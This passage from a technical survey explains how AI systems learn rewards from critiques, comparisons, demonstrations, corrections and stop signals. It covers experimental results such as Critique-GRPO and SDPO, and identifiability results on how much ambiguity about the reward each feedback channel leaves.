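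The first sum covers the original answers and the second covers the revisions. For an original answer, rᵢₜ is the current probability of word t divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For a revision, ρⱼₜ = p/(p + γ), where p is the probability the model now gives the word when the critique is not in its input. This formula gives more weight to words the model would have been unlikely to write unaided. If γ is 0.1, raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 increases ρ from 0.33 to 0.50, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increases ρ by less than 0.01.

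Zhang and colleagues trained models on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They tried three kinds of critique. One only stated that the answer was incorrect, another added the right answer, and the third assessed the solution step by step. Fixed rules produced the first two, and an AI model, such as GPT-4o, wrote the third. Average accuracy was as follows:

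| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Imitating correct revisions | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| Rewards alone (better of two versions) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, right answer added | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The method in the second row, which is close to that of Scheurer and colleagues, did much worse than rewards alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method beat rewards alone by 4.4 points, but 2.0 of those came from telling the model that it was wrong and letting it try again. Without the extra weight on unlikely words, the step-by-step version reached only 44.0%.

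### When a correct comment doesn't help

A model can misread a comment or ignore it. In the experiment with Reddit posts, the chosen revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the comment. Scheurer and colleagues also asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 followed the instruction exactly in 38.5% of cases, and a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so in 8.2%. Today's small models are far better at following instructions, but how well a model uses feedback still depends on its ability. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose probabilities with the feedback in its input were a poor guide.

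Long comments can be harder to use than short ones. Chen and colleagues found that the more bugs a comment covered, the less often the repaired program passed its tests. They suggest splitting such comments so that the model handles one point at a time.

Other comments are correct and easy to understand but give the model nothing to act on. After reinforcement learning, a model still failed about 29% of its training problems in all four attempts, and Zhang and colleagues asked it to revise those answers. When the critique stated only that the answer was wrong, 2.1% of revisions succeeded. Adding the correct answer didn't help (2.0%), presumably because a final number doesn't show where the reasoning failed. With step-by-step critiques, 36.5% of revisions succeeded, even though about 40% of those critiques were invalid. If no revision succeeds, Critique-GRPO has only zero rewards to compare,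 so the critique does not change the model's weights.

A useful critique can also lose some of its value when it is reduced to a simpler signal. Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over all the words in an answer, so that the feedback produced a single number per answer. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. Averaging therefore kept the benefit of a better overall judgement but lost the benefit of showing which words to change. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct, the method that learns from second attempts did clearly worse.

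### What changes when people write the comments

Much of the recent evidence comes from feedback that no person wrote:

| Study | Who or what wrote the feedback | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Paid annotators | A language model's estimate |
| Chen and colleagues | Paid annotators | Automatic tests |
| Wang and colleagues | People, for part of the data | Human preferences |
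| Li and colleagues | People, for part of the data | Human preferences |
| Hübotter and colleagues | A program, and the model's own solutions | Automatic tests |
| Song and colleagues | A larger AI model | Known answers or an AI judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed rules or AI models | Known answers or the critic's verdict |

The algorithms accept any text, so a human critique could replace an error message without changing the mathematics, but it would cost far more. Annotators for Chen and colleagues took 27 minutes on average to write a comment and a repair, at $23 per pair. At that rate, one pair for each of the 4,000 problems that Zhang and colleagues used would take 1,800 hours and cost $92,000. Annotators would then have to write new comments as the model's answers changed.

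Reward models that write critiques need only a fixed number of critiques from people and supply the rest themselves. Li and colleagues used one to train a small chatbot, whose score on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 when the reward model had learned only from choices. But Wang and colleagues found that human critiques can hurt when they cover only part of the data. Rewarding good critiques on that part and only correct choices on the rest worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether, so they used a second model to cover the rest.

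Human comments are most valuable where no program can check the answer, but in those cases a developer also has no tests to filter out bad revisions. Scheurer and colleagues had to rely on a language model to choose among revisions of the summaries. Its choices beat random ones 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time. The model was therefore a weak filter, and the evaluators may have preferred longer revisions, a preference that a model trained on them would learn.

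Comments from people can also be mistaken, whereas an error message from a program that has just crashed is almost always accurate. SDPO's loss contains no reward, so a confident but false comment can move the probabilities as far as a true one. Hübotter and colleagues tried mixing in the rewards,

A = λ · A_GRPO + (1 − λ) · A_SDPO,

where λ sets the weight of the reward. This helped a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose use of feedback was unreliable, and slightly hurt one with 8 billion. With fallible human comments, even a capable model might benefit from the reward term, but the experiment used only machine feedback and can't settle the question.

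## Ranking channels by what unlimited feedback would reveal

Even unlimited feedback through one channel can leave some ambiguity about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity remains for numerical scores, comparisons and demonstrations. Their results give a ranking of these channels that ignores the cost of collecting feedback.

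### Sorting reward functions into groups

Skalse and colleagues treat a channel as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns all the feedback that a person with that reward function would give. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), because no amount of feedback in that channel can separate them. Channel f is no more ambiguous than channel g if, for every pair of reward functions,

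f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Each of f's groups then fits inside one of g's, so anyone with all of f's feedback could in principle work out g's feedback.

In a small example, a rater judges two programs, A and B, and the developer considers only four reward functions. The rater calls a program "right" if its reward is positive.

| Reward function | Score for A | Score for B | Verdicts | Comparison |
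|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 2 | 1 | both right | A is better |
| R₂ | 1 | 2 | both right | B is better |
| R₃ | −1 | −2 | both wrong | A is better |
| R₄ | −2 | −1 | both wrong | B is better |

Exact scores separate all four reward functions, so they rank above verdicts and comparisons. Verdicts and comparisons can't be ranked against each other. Of the two, only the comparison separates R₁ from R₂, and only the verdicts separate R₁ from R₃.

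The result is a lattice, a partial order in which any two channels have a closest neighbour above them and a closest neighbour below them. The neighbour above is the two channels used together, and the neighbour below is the information they share, which a developer could learn from either one alone. In this example, verdicts and comparisons together identify the reward function, but they share no information.

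If g stands for a particular use instead of a second channel, the same definition shows whether a channel is good enough for that use. A developer who only wants to release the better program needs g to return "A" or "B", and the comparison is enough for that while the verdicts aren't. A developer deciding whether to release either program needs the verdicts. Ambiguity about the reward function does no harm if all the remaining candidates lead to the same decision.

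### Potential shaping

When a system acts over many steps, much of the ambiguity concerns when it receives its reward. Skalse and colleagues use discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a change called potential shaping never affects which behaviour is best. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a to

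R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot can pass through a hall on its way to a goal, and the hall has a potential of 10 while every other state has 0. Entering the hall adds 9 to the robot's reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. If the robot leaves one step after entering, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If it stays in the hall, it loses 1 on every step, and the discounted total of those losses also approaches 9.

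The total reward for a full trajectory that starts in state s therefore changes by −Φ(s), whatever the system does afterwards. Every option in s shifts by the same amount, so the best option and the gaps between options stay the same. A person who acts on the shaped reward function thus behaves exactly like one who acts on the original, and watching them for longer doesn't help distinguish the two functions.

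### Where the channels fall

The table below assumes a fixed environment and rewards that can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and "noiseless" ones are always right. An imperfect expert usually picks better actions, and the learner knows the pattern of its mistakes.

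| Channel | What unlimited feedback leaves open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for clips | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Exact scores for whole trajectories | Also unreachable steps, and shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Also shaping with any one potential shared by all starting states | Yes |
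| Demonstrations by an imperfect expert | Also all other shaping, and how reward is divided among chance outcomes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Nearly everything except which actions are best | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything but their order and sign | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale and the same shaping as for noisy comparisons | Not always |

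Ambiguity grows or stays the same with each row, from exact scores for clips down to demonstrations by an optimal expert. Comparisons have no fixed place in this order. Noisy comparisons of clips reveal more than exact scores for whole trajectories, although a score seems more informative than a comparison.

Clips reveal more than whole trajectories because they can end at any point. A clip can stop in the hall, after the robot has received the extra 9 and before any of it has been subtracted, so the clip's score exposes the shaping. A whole trajectory's score includes both the extra 9 and the later deductions that offset it. A clip can also be empty, with a reward of 0, and comparing a single step with an empty clip gives the scale a zero point, much as the option to reject an output did for Rho and Lee.

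An optimal expert shows which actions are best but not by how much. The learner can infer even this only if the expert sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. Otherwise the learner can't assume that unused actions are worse, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An imperfect expert's mistakes provide more information. If β is 1 and the expert takes one of two actions 88% of the time, that action is worth 2 points more than the other.

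Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that unlimited demonstrations by an imperfect expert determine the order of all policies from best to worst. An optimal expert's demonstrations generally don't, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, but they are enough if the developer only wants the best policy for the same environment. The full order becomes useful when a training algorithm can't find the best policy and has to choose among flawed ones.

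Skalse and colleagues don't analyse corrections or stop signals. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adds both and finds that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the least ambiguity, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. The order changes when feedback is limited.

Neither study ranks critiques. Ranking them would require a function that maps each reward function to the critiques a person with it would write, and nobody has a realistic one. If raters could write anything, they could write out the entire reward function, so critiques would tie for first place by definition. That ranking would not show how much real raters convey. Skalse and colleagues had to exclude a similar trick for demonstrations, because an expert could encode the whole reward function in the decimal places of the probability of choosing one action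 over another.

### Why a rater's mistakes can help

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the error rate depends on the size of the difference. If a rater prefers A to B with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)).

A rater who never errs prefers A every time, whether A is slightly better or far better.

This can matter for the choice of policy when outcomes are random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a side road, which always gets a parcel there in the afternoon, or a motorway, which gets it there in the morning half the time and the next day otherwise. Two possible customers value the outcomes differently, and both give 0 to no delivery:

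| Customer | Morning | Afternoon | Next day | Average for motorway | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | Motorway |
| Not in a hurry | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Side road |

Both customers prefer morning to afternoon, afternoon to next day, and next day to no delivery. If they never make mistakes, they give identical answers to every comparison between outcomes, so the robot can't learn which route to take. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the customer in a hurry chooses morning over afternoon 99.8% of the time and the other does so 73% of the time. The robot can then recover the differences of 6 and 1 from these frequencies and choose the correct route.

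Asking about gambles solves the problem even if people choose without mistakes. The customers disagree about whether a guaranteed afternoon delivery is better than an even chance of morning or next-day delivery. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noiseless choices between gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward function except for its scale, potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for steps the system can't reach. None of these differences affects the best policy in that environment. The proof uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which derives numerical utilities from choices between gambles.

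The advantage of noise depends on two strong assumptions, one of which is unlimited data. The customer in a hurry would choose afternoon over morning only about once in 400 comparisons, so the robot would have to ask the same question many times to measure the difference.

The other is that errors have the assumed form. If β is unknown but constant, the robot can still compare the sizes of the differences. The step from afternoon to morning is twice as large as the step from next day to afternoon for the customer in a hurry, and a third as large for the other customer. But if the customer in a hurry paid less attention to the question about morning and afternoon, so that β was 1/6 for that question alone, they would choose morning 73% of the time, as the other customer does, and the robot would take the wrong road.

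*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that even unlimited comparisons don't correct the errors that uneven attention causes. Inattention also makes each answer less informative, and when attention is already low, halving it cuts the information about the rewards to about a quarter. At the extreme, a rater who chooses at random gives answers that are as unpredictable as possible but contain almost no information about the difference in rewards.

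### Combining channels that have no ranking

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two channels can't be ranked against each other, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. Two reward functions look the same in the combined feedback only if they look the same in both channels. Because the channels can't be ranked, each one separates some pair that the other leaves together, so adding it splits at least one group of indistinguishable reward functions.

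In the delivery robot example, a demonstration can show which route the customer would choose, which noiseless comparisons of outcomes can't reveal. But a demonstration of the side road fits both the unhurried customer and one who prefers afternoon deliveries to morning ones, and a comparison can tell these two apart. The developer therefore learns more from both kinds of feedback together than from either alone.

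The theorem doesn't apply to channels that can be ranked against each other. If a developer already has unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories and the rater follows the assumed formula, demonstrations in the same environment add no information, because the developer could have predicted them. Skalse and colleagues caution that most of the channels they studied seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, so mixing channels may help less than the theorem suggests. They expect collecting feedback in several environments to help more.

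Scores for whole trajectories and estimates of the average future reward from each action in each state leave different ambiguities. The scores show how much better a lucky outcome is than an unlucky one, but not when the reward arrives. The estimates show the average reward still to come at every point, but not how it is divided between lucky and unlucky outcomes. It is hard to imagine a person supplying the estimates directly, so this pair is more useful as an illustration than as advice.

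### When the environment changes

A learned reward function that is harmless in one environment can give bad advice in another. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery floor. When it tries to move right, it lands on the square to the right, the one diagonally up and to the right, or the one diagonally down and to the right, each with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Two reward functions could have these values:

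| Actual movement | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right (up or down) | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left (up or down) | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under R₂, trying to move right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, as it does under R₁. Under both, trying to move left earns −1 on average and trying to move up or down earns 0, so a person with either reward function gives the same demonstrations. But if the floor dries and every move goes straight, R₁ rewards moving right and R₂ rewards moving left. A system that had learned R₂ from someone who wanted R₁ would then move left when the person wanted it to move right.

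Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between two environments, however slightly, you can choose any average reward for that action in the new environment and some reward function will produce it while fitting the old demonstrations perfectly. Skalse and Abate measure the same problem as a distance between reward functions, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible distance. Even after a tiny change in the probabilities, reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

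Comparing clips would separate R₁ from R₂, because straight and diagonal moves both occur on the slippery floor and the rater can judge each one separately. Scores for whole trajectories would usually separate them too, but they are vulnerable to a change in the discount rate. Suppose the hall has a potential of 100, so entering it adds 90 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 100. At a discount rate of 0.9, the penalty for leaving counts as 90 and the two changes cancel. If the developer later runs the robot with a rate of 0.8, the penalty counts as only 80, and going through the hall seems 10 points better than it is. With a potential of 1,000, the error would be 100 points. A large enough potential can outweigh everything else in the reward function, even if the two discount rates are nearly equal.

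Comparisons of clips don't have this weakness, since they reveal the shaping. But no channel in the ranking determines the rewards for steps that were impossible during training. If a new environment makes those steps possible, the system's behaviour depends on the rewards its learning algorithm happened to assign to them.

The developer can rule out cases like the slippery floor by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. This excludes R₁ and R₂. If the task also has a single starting state, demonstrations by an imperfect expert leave the same ambiguity as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories. But the assumption has to match what the person actually values. The parcel customers would have to care which road the robot took and not when the parcel arrived.

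Feedback from more than one environment reduces the ambiguity without requiring this assumption. If the person also demonstrated the task on a dry floor, the learner would see them move right and could discard R₂.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The ranking assumes that the learner knows exactly how a person's feedback depends on their reward function. Skalse and Abate study learning from demonstrations when this assumption is false. How much error a learner can tolerate depends on which model of the person it uses.

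A learner that assumes an optimal expert has no guarantee if the expert is anything else. There is more room for error if the learner assumes a Boltzmann expert, an imperfect one who chooses actions according to the exponential formula. The learner still finds the best policy if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of the other choices. But to be sure of ordering all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the value of β.

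With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless here because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Mistakes occur at their true rates and reveal the relative sizes of the rewards. A wrong β ruined learning from demonstrations in the experiments by Baur and colleagues, but those experiments used limited data, where an overestimated β makes the learner treat chance mistakes as strong evidence.

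More data doesn't make mistakes about the environment or the discount rate harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in either one can leave the learned reward function at least 0.5 from the true one, on the scale from 0 to 1. This result applies to optimal experts and to the usual models of imperfect ones. The cause is the same as when the environment changes. If the learner assumes one discount rate and the person uses another, at least one of them differs from the rate the system will later use.

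Many psychological studies suggest that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, instead of at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate) shows that demonstrations by such people generally don't contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the learner models their discounting correctly.

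Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have large effects. If similar reward functions always lead to similar behaviour, as they do in the usual models of imperfect experts, no limit on the observation error guarantees a distance below 1. The proof relies on people with only a very slight preference for one action. They choose almost at random, so a tiny change in the observed frequencies of their choices can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate consider reward functions this close to indifference unlikely and suggest excluding them.

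The other results are also worst cases. They show that some reward function leads the learner to make large errors, but not that a typical one does. A reward function that gives a robot 900 points for entering a hall and deducts 1,000 for leaving is an odd description of what anyone wants. Skalse and Abate note that large errors could be unlikely if people's reward functions tend to be simple and the learner prefers simple explanations. The learner's model of the person would still need to be robust to the mistake for simple reward functions.

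## Ranking channels by what each query teaches

Real feedback budgets are limited, so developers also need to know which channel teaches the most in the first few queries. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a July 2026 paper by Ali Larian, Qian Lin and colleagues, ranks four channels in a small simulated grid by how many reward functions they rule out. The order depends on the budget:

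| Rank | Five queries | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
| 2 | Comparisons | Corrections |
| 3 | Corrections | Demonstrations |
| 4 | Stop signals | Stop signals |

### How one answer narrows the possibilities

Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how often the robot steps on each kind of floor. If Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals for trajectory ξ and w lists the weights, the total reward is w · Φ(ξ). A person who never errs and prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ then shows that

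w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

Feedback in all four channels reduces to conditions of this form. Consider the robot and the delicate rug again, with two features. A step onto plain floor has weight p and a step onto the rug has weight q. The true values are p = −1 and q = −5, because the move costs 1 and the damage costs 4. Suppose there are only three routes to the goal:

| Route | Plain steps | Rug steps | True reward |
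|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Direct | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| Wandering | 8 | 0 | −8 |

Each possible pair (p, q) is a point on a disk centred on zero. Someone who chooses the detour over the direct route shows that 4p ≥ p + q, or q ≤ 3p. The boundary of this condition is a straight line through the centre, so the choice rules out exactly half the disk. Any other condition of this form also rules out half, so one comparison, one correction and one stop signal are equally informative by this measure.

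A demonstration of the detour gives more information, because the person rejected both other routes. It also shows that 4p ≥ 8p, so p can't be positive. Together, the two conditions leave a wedge covering 5% of the disk, in which the penalty for a rug step is at least three times the penalty for a plain step.

More demonstrations from the same square add no information, because the person takes the detour every time. If we instead ask the person to compare the two worse routes, and they prefer the direct route to the wandering one, we learn that p + q ≥ 8p, or q ≥ 7p. This shrinks the wedge to 3% of the disk, and the penalty for a rug step is now between three and seven times the penalty for a plain step.

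That upper limit matters if someone rearranges the room so that avoiding the rug takes ten plain steps. After the comparisons, the robot can infer that the direct route is no worse than eight plain steps, so it should cross the rug. After the demonstrations alone, a rug step could still be as bad as 20 plain steps, so the robot can't determine which route is better.

### From one query to twenty

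Larian and colleagues also measured how much of the disk remained after 1 to 20 random queries, averaging over 100 draws for each number of queries. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, while a single comparison left a wide one. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries, but corrections and stop signals levelled off with much more of the disk remaining. The researchers describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations, but in their measurements demonstrations stay ahead throughout, so any crossover in this grid comes after 20 queries.

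The levelling off occurs because later answers mostly repeat earlier ones. A stop signal compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself, and a correction compares two trajectories with the same start. In this grid, these comparisons produce lines through the centre of the disk that tend to point in similar directions. If two lines are only 10 degrees apart, the second answer may reduce the remaining share of the disk only from 50% to 47%.

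The study's way of counting queries favours demonstrations, because a whole demonstration counts as one query even though it contains a choice at every step. Someone who makes four moves with four options each time rejects 12 alternatives, while a comparison rejects one. The simulated demonstrator also never makes a mistake. A mistake by a real demonstrator would give the system several false conditions at once.

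### How much of the ranking follows from the definitions

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than any of the other three channels. This follows mostly from their definitions, in which every demonstration, correction and stop signal is a comparison between trajectories with the same start. The answers to all possible comparisons therefore already include the feedback from the other channels.

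This shows only that comparisons do at least as well. They do strictly better only if some comparison has an answer that the other channel doesn't imply. The paper assumes such a comparison exists, so the strict ranking holds only in environments where one does.

For corrections, the assumption requires at least two starting points. If all trajectories start in the same place, as they do in the rug example, unlimited corrections can link any two of them, and corrections rank equally with comparisons. The same would apply to chatbots if we treat the user's request as the starting point. Raters usually compare answers to the same request, and a correction also relates two answers to one request, so comparisons would rank higher only if raters also compared answers to different requests.

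Under the paper's definitions, corrections do at least as well as demonstrations, though the paper doesn't prove that they rank higher. Unlimited corrections include every case in which the person replaces a trajectory with the best one. They add information only when people improve a trajectory without making it the best. For example, someone who changes the wandering route into the direct one reveals an upper limit on the penalty for crossing the rug, while someone who always substitutes the detour reveals no more than a demonstrator.

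The definitions don't determine whether demonstrations rank above stop signals, because neither channel includes the other. A stop on a bad route can compare two inferior trajectories, which a demonstration never does. The evidence for this part of the ranking comes from a single grid layout. The order could differ in other layouts, because the ambiguity that remained after every optimal demonstration varied widely across the 200 small layouts that Larian and colleagues sampled.

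The proof also seems to conflict with the case of the delivery robot, where error-free comparisons couldn't identify the right route but a demonstration could. The difference is that the robot's deliveries had random outcomes. When each action has one certain result, choosing a route is the same as choosing a trajectory. But a customer who demonstrates the motorway chooses an even chance of a morning or next-day delivery. If m, a and n are the values of morning, afternoon and next-day delivery, the robot learns that

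½m + ½n ≥ a.

Comparisons between single deliveries show only that m ≥ a ≥ n. The demonstration is no longer a special case of a comparison, so the proof doesn't apply. The two results are compatible if the ranking covers only environments without chance, the only kind Larian and colleagues use in their experiments.

Comparisons can recover the missing information if each trajectory contains several deliveries. The robot could ask whether one morning and one next-day delivery are better than two afternoon deliveries. With the values used earlier, the customer in a hurry prefers the morning and next-day pair by 11 to 8, and the other customer prefers the two afternoon deliveries by 8 to 6.

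### When stop signals beat comparisons

Larian and colleagues then tested how well the learned rewards worked in new layouts. They used two simulated worlds, each with 50 layouts that shared one reward function, and kept ten layouts for testing. In one world, the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. The reward weights were −8 for stepping on lava, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step.

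A simulated teacher who knew the true reward chose the layouts and queries that would rule out the most other possible rewards, and continued until it could rule out no more. Every channel then led to perfect behaviour in new layouts of the plain grid and nearly perfect behaviour in the lava world. Stop signals needed feedback from more layouts than the other channels did. In the lava world, the teacher used an average of 12.0 layouts for stop signals, 7.5 for comparisons, 6.9 for corrections and 5.5 for demonstrations.

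When the researchers drew the same number of queries at random, every channel did worse, and stop signals beat comparisons in the lava world. Most stops came just before the robot entered the lava, so they gave information about the largest weight. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons taught the robot little about that weight.

The timing of a stop signal already identifies the dangerous moment, which leaves the developer less to select than with a comparison, where they have to find an informative pair. Developers can't copy the simulated teacher because it needed to know the reward function in advance. A channel's rank in practice therefore depends on how well they can choose queries without that knowledge.

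### Counting trials when the feedback is in words

A critique is hard to draw as a line through a disk. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) instead study how many actions a learner may need to try before feedback on them determines the rewards of the rest.

The learner never sees a reward. It has a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action. It can also check a hypothesis η against the feedback o it received on action a, using a penalty ℓ(a, o, η) that is zero if the two are consistent. For example, the comment "Line 14 counts exams the student missed" eliminates every hypothesis under which line 14 is correct.

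An action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if any two hypotheses η and η′ that the earlier feedback can't separate also agree about the reward of a. In symbols,

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε.

Here O is feedback that η′ would produce, ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis gets on that feedback, and ε is the tolerated error. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance of at least ε, no action depends on the ones before it. When it is small, feedback on a few actions is enough to predict the rewards of all the others. It is named after the eluder dimension, an older measure for learners who observe rewards directly.

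Xu and colleagues apply this to a problem with L reasoning steps and S options at each step, where only one sequence is right. The last column below works out the worst case for ten steps with five options each:

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Dimension grows at most as | Most failures before success |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | Sᴸ | 9,765,624 |
| Position of the first error | S × L | 40 |
| Correct version of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
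| The whole solution | a constant | 1 |

A learner told only "wrong" may have to try every sequence. If it is also told where the first error is, it can solve one step at a time, with at most four failures per step. A correction removes the need to search within a step, and a demonstration of the whole solution removes the need to search at all. Demonstrations teach the most per query here, as they did in the grid with five queries.

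The exponential reduction comes from knowing where the error is, which a rater could show by highlighting a step. Adding the correct version of that step reduces the remaining dimension by a further factor of S, which removes four-fifths of it when there are five options. Highlighting the step would therefore provide much of this critique's value.

The example also assumes that the learner starts with no information about which options are good. A model that already gets most steps right will sometimes solve the whole problem, so it can learn from positive verdicts too.

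Zhang and colleagues cite this theory to support their method for training on critiques. They had their model revise its answers to the problems it still failed after training with rewards alone. It solved 7% of these problems when told only that its answer was wrong, and 55% when given step-by-step critiques.

### When critiques are never worse than rewards

Xu and colleagues prove that learning from critiques is no harder than learning from rewards, as measured by these dimensions, if the critiques are "discriminative". This means that there is a constant C such that, for every action a and every alternative hypothesis η′,

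|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · E[ℓ(a, o, η′) − ℓ_min(a)],

where η is the true hypothesis and o is the critique. Any hypothesis that is wrong about an action's reward must also conflict with the critique, and a larger error in the reward requires a larger conflict.

A critique meets this condition if it contains a clear verdict and the learner can understand it. The comment "The variable names are unclear" doesn't, because it could describe a program that works or one that fails. The one-bit label would have helped the learner more. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting a verdict with every comment.

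The theory also requires that the learner's set of hypotheses include the true one, and that no other hypothesis fit the critiques better on average. A rater can make occasional mistakes without violating the second condition, but can't consistently blame the wrong line.

Even with discriminative critiques, the guarantee applies to the dimension, so a particular learning method may still be slower. For the paper's general method, the bound on total lost reward over T trials grows roughly as T^(3/4), compared with √T for standard methods that observe rewards. Xu and colleagues recover the √T rate only by assuming more about the penalty ℓ.

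The dimension can also make an easy problem look impossible. If a comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner only has to follow the advice. Nor can the dimension be calculated directly for a language model learning from real comments, so a developer can't use the theory to work out how many labels a critique is worth.

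### What comments add to preferences in real data

HelpSteer3 allows a more direct measurement, because its annotators gave several kinds of feedback on the same answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Three to five annotators judged each pair. Each rated one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, or rejected both, and justified the choice in one or two sentences.

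*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* uses these data to estimate how much each message helps predict which answer the majority preferred. A simple classifier first uses one annotator's preference, then adds the strength of that preference, and finally adds the comment. The gain in prediction at each stage, measured in bits, is the information the new message adds. The preference supplied most of the information, and the strength and the comment added only a little.

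Comments were much more useful for predicting how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. They added 0.892 bits of information beyond the direction of the preference, compared with −0.004 bits when the researchers shuffled the comments among annotators. Strength has three levels, so it contains at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the comments provided more than half of that information.

The first result depends heavily on the choice of target, the majority preference, which summarizes individual preferences, including the one the classifier sees. Wang and colleagues had also removed outlying annotations and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. If one annotator agrees with the majority 95% of the time and each answer is equally likely to win, that annotator's preference provides 0.71 bits of the 1 bit possible, so even a perfect comment could add no more than 0.29 bits.

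The order of the messages also affects how much credit each one gets. A comment such as "Response 2 is better because it uses the right formula" reveals the preference by itself, but it gets no credit for that because the classifier has already seen the preference. It also gets no credit for identifying the formula as the reason, because the majority preference doesn't record reasons. The survey warns that the most informative kind of feedback depends on the goal.

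The result for strength may be biased in the other direction. Annotators wrote the comments to justify their ratings, and someone who writes "slightly better" has repeated the rating in words. Shuffling the comments rules out chance as an explanation, but not this repetition.

Training on the same dataset gives a different view of what comments add. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained AI models to choose the better of two answers. One version learned only from whether its choice was right. Another learned from the human comments through self-distillation, the method in which a model with the feedback in its input teaches the same model without it. A third used the comments but ignored the 70% of word positions where the comment most reduced the model's uncertainty, to keep it from memorising particular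 phrases. The larger models had the following accuracy on outside tests:

| Test | Labels only | Comments | Comments, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Staying on topic | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (one of two tests) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average over both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Comments helped where the model had to decide which qualities matter, but hurt on this mathematics test, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. Without the selection of positions, the gains and losses cancelled out. The experiment changed the training algorithm along with the feedback, so the comments may not be the only cause of the gains.

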